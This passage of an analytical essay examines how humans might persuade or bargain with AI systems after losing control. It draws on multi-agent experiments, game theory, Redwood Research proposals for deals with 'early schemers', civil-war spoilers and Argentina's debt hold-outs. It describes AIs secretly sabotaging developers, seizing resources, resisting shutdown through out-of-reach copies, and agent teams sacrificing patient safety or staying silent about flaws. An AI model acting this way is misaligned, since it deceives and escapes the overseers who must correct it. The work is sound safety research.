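In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts leave out resistance. People who see themselves losing influence may organize, and the expectation of very powerful AI could cause political upheaval before it arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that the drift would continue unopposed. It is a weaker reason to expect that people could regain influence once they had lost it, because they resist largely through votes, boycotts and strikes, which would have lost much of their force by then.

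### Giving every system the same message

Telling all the systems the same thing can make matters worse. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of 50 agents based on GPT models chose between roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all settle on one road.

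Self-interest keeps every system drawing water from the river, but it should have ended the jam on the road. The jam continued because the agents all responded to the warning in the same way, unlike the people. When 15 agents shared the roads with 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44.

Similar agents can do better when each receives different information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents tried to complete eight jobs using shared resources. Groups running a model called Sol completed an average of 6.0 jobs with no extra information, 5.1 when all nine agents received the same number, and 7.25 when each received a different number. Gemini also did best with different numbers, while Haiku made the same choice every time. Humans dealing with many similar systems might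 therefore do better by suggesting a different role to each than by sending them all the same appeal.

### Making someone responsible

A group can also do harm because each member leaves the problem to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers on the same tasks. Every agent in a team ran on the same model. The study tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs of each arrangement per model.

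In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 percent of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the safety goal, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to give up.

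The teams sacrificed safety more. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models. In a second task, the agents had to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, while the other four had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a model alone, or in one kind of team, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a different team.

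In both tasks, the manager divided the work into eight parts, and the programmers mostly kept to their own parts. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data and to discover that it was missing patients. When an agent did discover this, a team was less likely than a single agent to try to fix it. Some agents left the problem to a colleague, argued that it did not need fixing or said nothing.

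Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help in emergencies. Differences in testing, discovery and attempted repair accounted for 84 percent of the single agents' advantage in the sepsis task but only 16 percent in the news task, where the result could have been chance. The researchers observed these behaviors but did not assign them, so even the sepsis result does not prove that the behaviors caused the gap.

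The table shows how much each change improved on the ordinary team's safety score, in percentage points averaged over the five models.

| Change | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead, one of the eight programmers, was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any programmer's files. The manager wrote the specification to set out the safety goal before dividing up the work. The specification seems to have made the agents more cautious without making them test more. The gains from the group chat in the sepsis task and from the safety lead in the news task are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In a third set of tests, in which agents wrote consulting proposals,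 an independent ethics lead raised the scores of Opus 4.1 teams above those of a single agent.

In the sepsis task, the gap remained when every programmer was told that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. It also remained when programmers had to report their concerns to the manager. The ordinary team already had a manager in charge, who could only read the files and had to wait for others to notice a problem. The safety lead had both the duty to look for problems and the power to fix them.

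These agents all worked toward the same goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came closer to the production web by giving each user a separate agent. In one setting, agents for 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, while a single agent serving all the researchers achieved 64 percent. Large teams often stalled. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share that did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen.

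This supports the general point that agents working for different people can fail them all. But the agents in the experiment often did too little, so it is weaker evidence for the production web, in which companies do too much because they fear falling behind.

Adding a lead with no jobs of its own improved the results for the two Claude models at every team size, even when the lead could only give advice. In another setting, four agents had to get software changes approved before a deadline. Opus 5 agents without a lead that all knew the official order of priority did about as well as a team with one. A shared rule can sometimes replace a lead, at least among agents willing to follow it.

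### Creating a responsible party among rivals

In both experiments, humans wrote the instructions and the agents had little reason to resist them. Nobody could appoint a safety lead among forty rival systems outside human control. The other systems would also see a lead as a threat if it could change their work, and they could ignore it if it could only advise.

The rivals might accept a lead with a narrower job, such as measuring the river and announcing when everyone had to stop. Each would still gain 2.9 units a year by ignoring the announcement, so the lead would need to detect cheating and impose a larger penalty. Humans could impose the penalty if they still controlled something all the systems needed, such as electricity. An emergency circuit-breaker might impose it automatically, without anyone persuading the systems during the crisis. A voluntary arrangement would need the consent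 of many systems, which is a bargaining problem.

The more power a safety lead had, the more it would resemble a single ruler. If it could overrule all forty systems on every subject, it would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and humans would depend on its goals. Limiting its authority to one river or one power grid would reduce that danger, but humans would need a separate lead for each problem they wanted to solve.

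### One ruler to persuade

A single ruling system could save the river as soon as it accepted the humans' argument, because no rival would take the water it left. But if it refused, humans would have no other system to ask. Suppose humans have a 30 percent chance of persuading any system, whether it rules alone or is one of forty. With a single ruler, they have a 30 percent chance of saving the river. With forty systems that decide independently, they would persuade twelve on average and would almost certainly persuade at least one, but they would practically never persuade all forty. Persuading twelve would be enough if the river could recover while the other twenty-eight kept drawing from it, but not if those twenty-eight could still drain it.

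People who fail to persuade a human dictator can still appeal to the soldiers and officials who carry out the orders. Kulveit and colleagues note that even autocrats depend on people who can refuse. An AI ruler whose soldiers and officials were copies of itself might not have that weakness, since an argument that failed with one copy would probably fail with the rest.

Even if a single AI ruled, persuading it in one conversation might not change what all its copies did. In the sepsis task, teams of nine agents running on the same model often missed harm that one agent working alone would have caught. Likewise, a dominant system with millions of copies could agree in one conversation to protect the river, while the copies running the pumps carried on because the river was outside their task. Before relying on the agreement, humans would need to know whether any copy had the job of applying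 it everywhere and the power to change what the others did.

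## Bargaining with a single AI counterpart

A dominant AI system that couldn't be persuaded by argument might still accept a deal if both sides would be better off with a deal than without one. Suppose the system and humanity have to divide 100 units of resources, such as land, energy and computers. The share humanity could get would depend mainly on each side's disagreement point, which is what that side would end up with if the talks failed.

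### Dividing 100 units

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for such cases, the Nash bargaining solution. If both sides value every unit equally, each gets its disagreement point plus half the surplus, the amount an agreement adds to the sum of the two disagreement points.

Suppose humans and the AI will fight over 100 units if bargaining fails, and the fight would leave humans with 40 units and the AI with 30 and destroy the other 30. An agreement saves those 30 units, and the two sides split this surplus equally, so humans end up with 55 and the AI with 45. Now suppose the AI grows stronger, and a fight would leave it with 90 units and humans with none. The surplus is then only 10, and humans get 5. If the AI can take all 100 units without destroying any, there is no surplus to bargain over.

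With 100 units to divide, the rule comes to

humans' share = 50 + (H − A) / 2,

where H is the humans' disagreement point and A is the AI's. Humans can therefore gain as much by making failure worse for the AI as by making it better for themselves.

Real negotiators need not split the surplus evenly. A side that can wait longer or make the final offer may take most of it. An AI that did not age or go hungry could probably wait longer than people.

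The surplus exists because fighting is wasteful. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives an example in which a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. The expected value of war to each side is 40 percent of the resources, so both would prefer any division that gave each of them more than 40 percent.

### What humans could offer or threaten

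| Offer or threat | Why it might matter to the AI | When it loses value |
|---|---|---|
| Resources, such as chips | The AI gets them without a fight | The AI makes or seizes its own |
| Continued operation | The AI no longer risks shutdown | Humans can't shut it down anyway |
| Labor | The AI can use its computers for something else | Robots do the work more cheaply |
| Legal rights | The AI can own property and enforce contracts | Human courts lose their power |
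| An end to conflict | The AI saves what fighting would cost | The AI can win at almost no cost |
| Threat of shutdown | The AI might lose everything | Copies run where humans can't reach them |
| Threat to destroy infrastructure | The AI would lose part of what it hoped to win | The AI can rebuild it or do without it |

Human labor might keep its value longer than expected. Salib and Goldstein describe a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do it, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Economists call this the accountant's comparative advantage. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at everything might hire them to maintain its computers, so it could use all its computing power for something it valued more.

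The lawyer is short of time, but an AI could copy itself, so the argument depends on what else the AI is short of. If it is short of chips, it can pay people in food and electricity. If it is short of energy, everyone it keeps alive uses energy it wants, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then do better to seize the power supply and let people starve. Comparative advantage shows only that human work would be worth something to the AI. Wages might be too low to live on, and the AI might force people to work instead of paying them.

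Threats work by lowering the AI's disagreement point. In the example where failure gives the AI 90 units and humans none, if humans could destroy enough chip factories to leave the AI with only 50, their share of an agreement would rise from 5 units to 25. An off-switch with only a 30 percent chance of destroying the AI would also help. It would lower the AI's disagreement point from 90 to 63 and give humans 18.5 units, even if using the switch gained them nothing.

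A threat can also backfire. In the first example, failure to agree gives humans 40 units and the AI 30. If humans threatened a blackout that would take 30 units from them and 20 from the AI, their share would fall from 55 to 50, because they would lose more than the AI. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest threatening things that matter more to AIs than to people. One possibility is a device that would automatically cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI took over. Whether humans could cut off such supplies is a separate problem.

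### Why a promise may not be believable

If fighting is so wasteful, it is not obvious why anyone fights. The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives three reasons, which Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, published in 2025, applies to humans and AI:

- Each side may hide or exaggerate its strength. If humans expected to get 60 units from a fight and the AI expected 50, no division of 100 would satisfy both.
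- The two sides may want something that they cannot divide, although Fearon thought this was rare.
- One side may be unable to convince the other that it will keep an agreement. This is the commitment problem.

The commitment problem is especially serious when one side expects to grow stronger. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows how a large, rapid shift in power can lead to war even if both sides know everything about each other.

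Suppose humans and an AI have 100 new units to divide every year for ten years. A fight this year would settle the matter for the whole period, leaving humans with an average of 40 units a year and the AI with 30. From next year, however, the AI will be so strong that its disagreement point will be 90 a year and the humans' will be zero. Humans can then compare two totals:

fight now: 10 × 40 = 400

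make peace: at most 100 + 9 × 5 = 145

Humans and the AI would both prefer splitting the resources 55 to 45 every year to fighting. The split would give humans 550 units in total and the AI 450, compared with 400 and 300 from fighting. But from the second year the AI could get 95 units a year by reopening the deal, so humans have no reason to believe that it will settle for 45. Humans would therefore do better to fight, even if the AI gave them everything in the first year. If the contest lasted only two years, a large first transfer would solve the problem, because peace could then give humans up to 105 units and fighting only 80.

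An AI could make its promise more believable by giving up some of its strength at the start, for instance by letting humans control its power supply. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves freely, partly because a sudden gain in strength could upset an agreement. They would also limit AIs' privacy so people could judge how strong they were. After a loss of control, nobody could impose such limits, and an AI would accept them only if it still had a lot to lose from a fight.

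Humans have a commitment problem too. If they were regaining their strength, the AI would have to trust them not to switch it off as soon as they could.

### Trade as an alternative to a peace treaty

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, start from current law, under which an AI is its owner's property. A company may delete an AI whose goals it dislikes, and the police and courts would support the company. Salib and Goldstein model humans and AI as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone.

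| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Legal penalties would not deter the AI, because it already expects humans to delete it. A contract not to attack would not help either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would remain to enforce it.

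Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a simple right not to be deleted would keep the peace. Humans would still make the AI work for them, and the AI would accept this only if it got more than the 1,000 it could expect from fighting. Humans would want to keep more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone. Both conditions can hold if a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999.

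They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. A court can enforce an agreement of that size, and both sides are still there afterwards to make another. In the model, each side gains 3 from every trade, so after 1,667 trades it has more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

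This result assumes that the trading will continue. Salib and Goldstein write that if the two sides valued later trades less, they would generally just need more of them. But if each trade has a 0.06 percent chance of being the last, the expected total can never exceed

3 / 0.0006 = 5,000.

With one trade a day, that is roughly a 20 percent chance each year of the relationship ending. The payoffs are invented, so the exact threshold means little, but an AI that expected humans to become useless within a few years might well prefer to attack. Even when trade is worth more than war, peace is not guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too.

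The proposal is meant for AIs that are strong enough to threaten humanity but not strong enough to defeat it easily. Granting rights to a stronger AI would make no difference, because it would have no reason to cooperate. Trade could increase the danger if an AI used its earnings to become that strong and then attacked. Salib and Goldstein would therefore make the rights conditional on duties, such as not buying weapons and letting regulators monitor how the AI uses its computing power. The proposal depends on working courts, so it is better suited to preventing a loss of control than to recovering from one.

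### Paying an AI that cannot yet take over

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, proposes making deals even earlier, with "early schemers". These AIs secretly work against their developers but have at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. An early schemer would also expect its developers to replace it soon with a more capable model, whose goals might differ. Its disagreement point (what it gets without a deal) is therefore low, so even a modest offer might be better.

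In return for payment, the AI could demonstrate how it had been deceiving people, report security flaws and stop sabotaging safety research. This might help humans avoid losing control to a later model. The company would pay a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools to check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal, so the AI would have a reason to want humans to stay in control.

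How much an AI would accept to give up an attempt to seize resources would depend on its goals. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance of seizing all 100 units. If it values every unit equally, it should want at least 5 units. But if its satisfaction grows only with the square root of what it has, the attempt offers an expected satisfaction of 0.05 × √100, or 0.5, and a guaranteed quarter of a unit would satisfy it just as much.

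An AI would have good reason to doubt any such offer, because developers often test models in invented situations and control most of what the models learn. To address this problem, Lukas Finnveden proposes in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025) that companies adopt a public policy on when they will be honest with AIs. Companies could still withhold some information, for example by telling a model that part of what it had learned was false without saying which part. The paper also discusses a promise to compensate any AI that gives something up to help humans. That promise would probably need an upper limit, since no company could compensate an AI for giving up an 80 percent chance of taking over the world.

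Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, which was online by May 2026, turns the idea into detailed rules. A company would reserve a pair of tags for statements that it promised were true, and would stop ordinary users from inserting them. With two narrow exceptions, it would never knowingly put a false statement between the tags. It would publish a quarterly report on whether it had followed the policy. It would also keep the weights of every deployed model, unless the model asked it not to, so that it could compensate the model later. The saved weights would need protection from theft. The draft leaves open how firmly each rule would bind the company and how the company could change the rules.

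There is little evidence so far that payment changes what an AI does. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 Opus would stop lying to them if they let it object to tasks it did not want to do. They sometimes also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But offering money made no more difference than letting Claude take its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare.

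Several objections concern what each side could deliver. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* notes that a company cannot commit governments or future generations to anything, or guarantee that nobody will later confiscate an AI's money, since AIs cannot legally own property. The essay therefore favors small, quick payments that the AI can check and humans can't take back. Humans could fairly easily verify evidence an AI gave of its own misbehavior, but a promise not to take over would be harder to verify. The time for such deals may also be short. If AI improves very quickly, developers might go from not needing a deal to having nothing that a much stronger AI would accept.

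Payment could also create bad incentives. Transformer notes that if a company offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, an AI might scheme so that it had evidence to sell. Salib objects that an AI that confesses may get a bad bargain, because its developers might modify it or refuse to release it.

Others object to rewarding an AI for not doing harm. In the online discussion of *Making deals with early schemers*, one reader compared it to negotiating with terrorists. Another participant replied that refusing to pay ransoms makes sense because it discourages threats, whereas here the AI is already misaligned and humans are better off if it offers a deal. When a reader suggested punishing disloyal AIs instead, someone replied that this would be "immoral and an extremely bad idea", partly because powerful agents that threaten each other commit themselves to causing harm that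 benefits nobody.

These deals depend on humans being the stronger side. After a loss of control, the AI would do well even without a deal, and money in a trust fund would mean little to a system that could take the computers it wanted. Humans would also have much more to fear from a broken promise than the AI would.

### One agreement and nobody to enforce it

If humans reached terms with a single ruling AI, one agreement could cover every data center, power station and robot under its control. No holdout could spoil the deal or demand better terms for joining. As with persuasion, though, an agreement made in one conversation might not bind every copy of the AI. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the deal, but a ruling AI would control its own training, so humans would have to rely on it to do this.

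Humans would also have no competing buyer to offer more for their labor, and no court, army or rival AI to punish the ruling AI for breaking its word. The agreement would last only as long as the AI would be worse off breaking it. If the AI has 95 units and humans have 5, the AI has no reason to start a fight that would leave it with 90. But if it later found a way to win and end up with 98, it could reopen the agreement, and humans would get 1.

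Five percent of the world's resources might be enough for everyone to live comfortably. But recovery requires that people be able to renegotiate the terms, and they could do that only if they kept something that the AI wanted and couldn't seize or replace.

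## Bargaining with many AI counterparts

If one of several AI systems refused a deal, humans could turn to another, but this would help them only with some kinds of deal. Competition between the systems improves the terms humans get if any one system can provide what they want. When a deal needs every system's consent, each can demand something in return, and additional systems make an agreement harder to reach.

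In the examples below, each AI is a single counterpart, however many copies it runs.

### When any one AI will do

Suppose two rival AI systems each want the exclusive cooperation of the people who run a group of power stations. That cooperation is worth 100 units to the first AI and 60 to the second. If only the first AI existed and the people had no other use for their cooperation, an equal split of the surplus, as in the Nash solution, would give them 50. With both AIs bidding, the people can expect at least 60, because the second AI would beat any lower offer. The first AI could offer up to 100 without losing from the deal, so the final amount depends on how well each side bargains.

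A third AI that valued the cooperation at 90 would raise the minimum price to 90. More generally, if each AI's valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the second-highest of n valuations averages

100 × (n − 1) / (n + 1).

This comes to 33 for two AIs, 80 for nine and 95 for forty, so the first few rivals provide most of the benefit.

Humans can get these prices only if what they offer is scarce. If there were two AIs and three groups of people who could each supply all the electricity one AI needed, one group would have no buyer. That group would lower its price, and the others would have to follow. The AIs must also be unable to take what they want. If the first AI could seize the power stations at a cost of 20 units, it would never pay more than 20 for electricity.

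The rivals also must not fix the price together. The first AI could pay the second 5 units to withdraw and then pay humans only 50, which would leave it with 45 instead of the 40 it would keep by paying humans 60. If it had to pay three such rivals, it would keep only 35 and would do better to bid 60. A reader who replied to Redwood Research suggested that developers vary their training data so that successive misaligned AIs are less likely to side with each other. This might make price-fixing harder, but it could also leave humans with more separate demands to meet.

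Even a good price may not last, because the electricity could help the first AI defeat the second and end the competition that produced the price. Humans would therefore want payment in advance, or a short contract so that they could offer the next one to the other AI.

### When every AI has to agree

Suppose that forty AI systems can each reach the controls of a city's water supply, so the city is safe only if all forty leave it alone. Because an agreement with only thirty-nine would not protect the city, the last system to sign can demand a large part of what the whole agreement is worth. Every system can see this, so each would rather sign last. A party that withholds its consent to get better terms is called a hold-out, and enough hold-outs can stall an agreement that would benefit everyone.

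The share humans keep shrinks quickly as more systems have to agree. Suppose safe water is worth 100 units to humans, three systems have to agree, and humans pay each one as it signs. When humans reach the third system, they have already paid the first two, and the whole 100 depends on the third. If the two sides split that equally, the third system takes 50. Reaching that stage is therefore worth only 50 to humans, and an equal split gives the second system 25. By the same reasoning, the first system gets 12.5, and humans are left with 12.5. With nine systems, humans would keep only about 0.2.

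Separate prices can ruin a deal even when nobody delays. Suppose people want to protect up to 100 tracts of farmland, and each tract is safe only if every AI stays off it. The more the AIs charge per tract in total, the fewer tracts people will pay for:

tracts protected = 100 − total price.

Each AI sets its own price to earn as much as it can. If the others charge S in total, an AI that charges p earns p × (100 − S − p), which is highest when p is half of 100 − S. When all n systems do this, each one asks

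100 / (n + 1).

| Number of AIs | Price each asks | Total price | Tracts protected | Combined income of the AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 |
| 9 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 40 | 2.4 | 97.6 | 2.4 | 238 |

Together, the nine AIs earn less than one AI would, because each raises its price without considering the sales the others lose as a result. Humans fare worst, getting a fifth as much protected land as they would with one AI, at almost twice the price.

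The result depends heavily on the assumption that every AI's consent is essential. If consent from any eight of the nine were enough, humans could leave out whichever AI asked for the most. Each AI would then risk being left out, so they would compete by asking for less.

### Civil wars with many parties

Civil wars show how real organizations behave when several of them can block an agreement. For *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (2006), David Cunningham collected monthly data on all the parties to each civil war that began after World War II. Wars tended to last longer when they had more "veto players", the parties whose approval a settlement needs. According to *Testing the effect of veto players on duration* (2012), a veto player must have its own preferences about the outcome, a cohesive organization and enough military strength to carry on fighting alone.

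Cunningham gives several reasons for the pattern. With more veto players, fewer agreements are acceptable to all of them, and each has more trouble judging the others' strength. Alliances shift during the talks, and every party has a reason to hold out.

*The effects of veto players on conflict severity* (Cunningham, 2011) reports that a war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two. Cunningham's *Barriers to Peace in Civil Wars* covers more than 200 wars and finds that those with more veto players also cause more casualties and are followed by shorter periods of peace. Some of the correlation may run the other way, because a long war gives armed groups more time to split. Hold-outs are also only one of Cunningham's explanations, so the figures do not show how much of the delay hold-outs cause.

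Cunningham contrasts Rwanda with neighboring Burundi. In Rwanda, the two sides began talks early, used the results of their battles to judge how much to demand, and signed an agreement. In Burundi, the war went on for years before talks began, and another decade passed before all the significant rebel groups had left the conflict.

During Rwanda's peace negotiations, the rebels vetoed any role in the new government for the CDR, a party of extremists from the Hutu ethnic group. But in 1994 Hutu extremists rejected the resulting agreement and began a genocide that killed more than 800,000 people in less than three months. The civil war before it had killed about 10,000. Leaving out a hostile party can make an agreement easier to sign, but that party may still be able to destroy it.

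In *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, Stedman (1997) calls such parties "spoilers". They believe that a peace agreement threatens their power, worldview or interests, and they use violence to undermine it. Limited spoilers have fixed, modest demands. Greedy spoilers demand more when the risks are low. Total spoilers want all the power and will not compromise. In a version of the study published in 2000, Stedman compares five cases from the 1990s in which the United Nations (UN) was the main outside body overseeing the peace.

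| Party | Type of spoiler | Main strategy toward it | Did the strategy work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RENAMO, rebels in Mozambique | Limited | Concessions, combined with pressure to follow agreed norms | Yes |
| Khmer Rouge, rebels in Cambodia | Total | Going ahead with the peace process without them | Yes |
| State of Cambodia, the existing government | Greedy | Concessions | No |
| UNITA, rebels in Angola | Greedy | Concessions | No |
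| CDR, extremists in Rwanda | Total | A threat to withdraw UN peacekeepers | No |

The threat to withdraw peacekeepers from Rwanda was meant for President Juvénal Habyarimana, who had signed the agreement but was not carrying it out. It put pressure on him, but it also encouraged the CDR, which stood to gain if the peacekeepers left. Humans could make the same mistake with AI systems. If they threatened to end an agreement unless one system complied, they would encourage any other system that wanted it to fail.

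These cases support Stedman's advice to match the strategy to the type of spoiler, but only weakly, because he also used them to refine the theory. An article summarized in GSDRC's *Peace building and spoilers* adds that badly designed or imposed peace processes can encourage spoiling.

An AI with modest wants would resemble a limited spoiler, and humans could satisfy it with small concessions. A greedy spoiler might accept those concessions and then ask for more. A total spoiler might sign an agreement only to gain time, and Stedman notes that spoilers inside an agreement comply just enough to look sincere. Humans would have to work out which kind of spoiler they faced, possibly from very little evidence.

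### Argentina's creditors

In one case involving government debt, the hold-outs used courts instead of weapons. At the end of 2001, Argentina stopped paying $81.3 billion it owed private creditors. No bankruptcy court can cancel part of a country's debt, so each creditor could decide whether to accept less. In 2005 Argentina offered to exchange the old bonds for new ones worth much less. Creditors exchanged $62.3 billion of the $81.8 billion they were owed, or about 76 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service. *An analysis of Argentina's 2001 default resolution* (Guzman 2016) reports that the share reached 92.4 percent after a second offer in 2010.

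Several hedge funds refused. They had bought many of their bonds after the default, some for as little as 10 cents on the dollar, and they sued in New York for full payment plus interest. The group that first won owned only 0.6 percent of the defaulted debt. But the judge barred Argentina from paying the 92.4 percent until it had paid the winners in full, and threatened to penalize any bank that helped it do so. In July 2014 Argentina sent its next payment, but the bank handling it did not pass the money on to the creditors.

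Argentina's earlier attempt to discourage hold-outs made matters worse. It had promised the creditors who settled that if it voluntarily offered anyone better terms before the end of 2014, they could have those terms too. This reassured creditors who feared they would lose by signing early. But if Argentina had obeyed the court before the promise expired, about 93 percent of its creditors might have demanded the same treatment, which it could not afford.

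A new government settled in 2016. Guzman estimates that one fund, NML, had paid about $177 million for its bonds and received $2.426 billion, a return of roughly 1,270 percent. The whole process took almost 15 years.

Argentina may be an extreme case. An American appeals court called it a "uniquely recalcitrant" debtor, so some people expect other countries to avoid the same trouble. Guzman, a strong critic of the funds, argues that their profits will encourage more hold-outs. The legal scholar Anna Gelpern has called the view that the case is irrelevant to other countries "naive at best, manipulative at worst".

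The creditors' power came from a court that could block payments around the world. A rogue AI would have no such court, so its power as a hold-out would depend on the damage it could do. Humans could safely ignore a system that controlled 0.6 percent of the world's computers if the other systems' promises were valuable without it and it could not release a dangerous virus.

### Letting a majority decide

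The main remedy for hold-outs in debt markets is a collective action clause, a bond term that lets a large majority of creditors bind the rest. Fang, Schumacher and Trebesch (2020), in *Restructuring sovereign bonds*, studied 418 bonds in 23 restructurings since 1994. The final share of hold-outs was 10 to 20 percentage points lower in bonds with such a clause. When Argentina restructured its debt again in 2020, 93.5 percent accepted the deal and the clauses raised the share to 99 percent, according to The Japan Times (2021).

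A hold-out can block a deal more easily when the holders of each bond vote separately, as they do under the older clauses. These clauses usually require a 75 percent majority, so Buchheit and Gulati (2020) explain in *The Argentine Collective Action Clause Controversy* that a hold-out can block the clause by buying 25 percent of a single bond. If a country has ten bonds of equal size, that is 2.5 percent of its debt. If the holders of all ten voted together, the hold-out would need ten times as much.

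In 2012, Greece held separate votes on some of its foreign-law bonds and a single vote across 75 bonds under Greek law. More than half of the separate votes fell short of the required majority, and creditors held out on 6.4 billion euros of debt. The single vote passed with a two-thirds majority and bound every holder of the 75 bonds. Fang and colleagues simulated different voting rules for Argentina, Uruguay and Greece, and found that only a single vote would have brought in every creditor.

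The newer clauses seem to be working. The IMF's *A Stocktaking of the Current International Architecture for Resolving Sovereign Debt* (2025) found just one hold-out case in five recent restructurings of international bonds. In that case, one Sri Lankan bond missed the 75 percent threshold in a separate vote.

These clauses bind a minority because every buyer accepted them in advance and courts enforce them. An AI that had never agreed to majority rule would have no reason to obey a vote it lost, unless the majority could force it to.

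Humans could also borrow the minimum participation condition from the same restructurings. Sri Lanka's offer would take effect only if holders of 90 percent of its bonds accepted, so no bondholder risked being one of the few to give something up. AI systems could likewise promise to restrain themselves once enough others had made the same promise.

Choosing the minimum number of participants involves a trade-off. In the earlier river example, each of forty systems gains 3 units by drawing water and costs every system 0.1, so each ends with −1 if all of them draw. If an agreement needs only 31 systems to stop, those 31 end with −0.9, barely better than if all had drawn, while the nine that refuse end with 2.1, so every system would prefer to be one of the nine. If the agreement needs all forty, no system can benefit by staying out, but any system can block it and demand payment for joining.

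### Joint negotiators and separate deals

AI systems could also form an umbrella organization to negotiate for all of them. If the nine AIs in the farmland example did this, the organization would ask for a total price of 50 instead of 90. Humans would protect 50 tracts instead of 10, and each AI would earn about 278 units instead of 100.

But the organization would have to bind its members. If eight of them kept charging their share of the joint price, about 5.6 each, the ninth could leave, charge 27.8 and earn about 772. Humans would then get only 28 tracts, and the other eight would have reason to leave too.

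According to the IMF, the bondholders of Ukraine and Zambia each formed a single committee to negotiate, while those of Ghana and Sri Lanka each formed two. Banks, commodity traders and other lenders coordinated less, so governments had to negotiate with them one at a time. In four countries, some of these lenders still had no agreement well after the bondholders had settled. The lack of committees was probably only part of the reason, since the loans also varied widely and had no clauses letting a majority of lenders bind the rest.

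When humans need a deal with only one AI, and any of them would do, an umbrella organization weakens humans' bargaining position because it stops its members from bidding against each other. An organization that humans encouraged in order to protect farmland could later fix the price of electricity. Humans might therefore want to recognize it as a negotiator on only one subject, though they could not stop its members from discussing others.

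Humans could also make a separate deal with each system in turn. This works best when each deal is useful by itself, for example when one AI agrees to leave one power grid alone, because the last system to sign then has no power over the other deals. If the deals are useful only together, humans could withhold every payment until the last system signs. They would lose nothing if the talks failed, but the last system could still block the agreement.

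Separate deals also create suspicion about what others will get. The IMF reports that a lender may be reluctant to settle if it thinks another will receive better treatment. Humans could promise early signers the best terms that anyone received later, as Argentina did, but then any better terms given to one hold-out would have to go to all the early signers too. Even settling with that hold-out might not prevent further claims. Cruces and Samples (2016) warned that if Argentina settled with the funds that had won in court while the court's orders remained in force, it would be exposed to "the tyranny of the next litigant".

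Stedman's "departing-train" strategy, which worked against the Khmer Rouge, makes no concessions to a party that refuses to join an agreement. The other parties set a date and go ahead without anyone who has not joined by then. The threat to go ahead is believable only if the agreement can survive an attack by parties outside it, so humans would have to protect the AI systems that had signed.

### Who would enforce an agreement

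The commitment problem remains after all parties have signed an agreement. *Civil war termination* (2013) explains that rebels may have to disband their forces after a civil war, and the government can then break its promises to them. Countries that make peace usually keep their armies, so each can respond if the other cheats. An AI that surrendered its chips would be in the rebels' position, but one that kept them could still threaten humans.

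An outside guarantor can help in a civil war by protecting whichever side has disarmed. Outsiders can also influence who takes part in the talks and what the talks cover, as Cunningham (2011) points out in *Designing peace processes in multi-party civil wars*. Stedman thinks the conduct of these outsiders was the crucial difference between the cases where spoilers succeeded and those where they failed.

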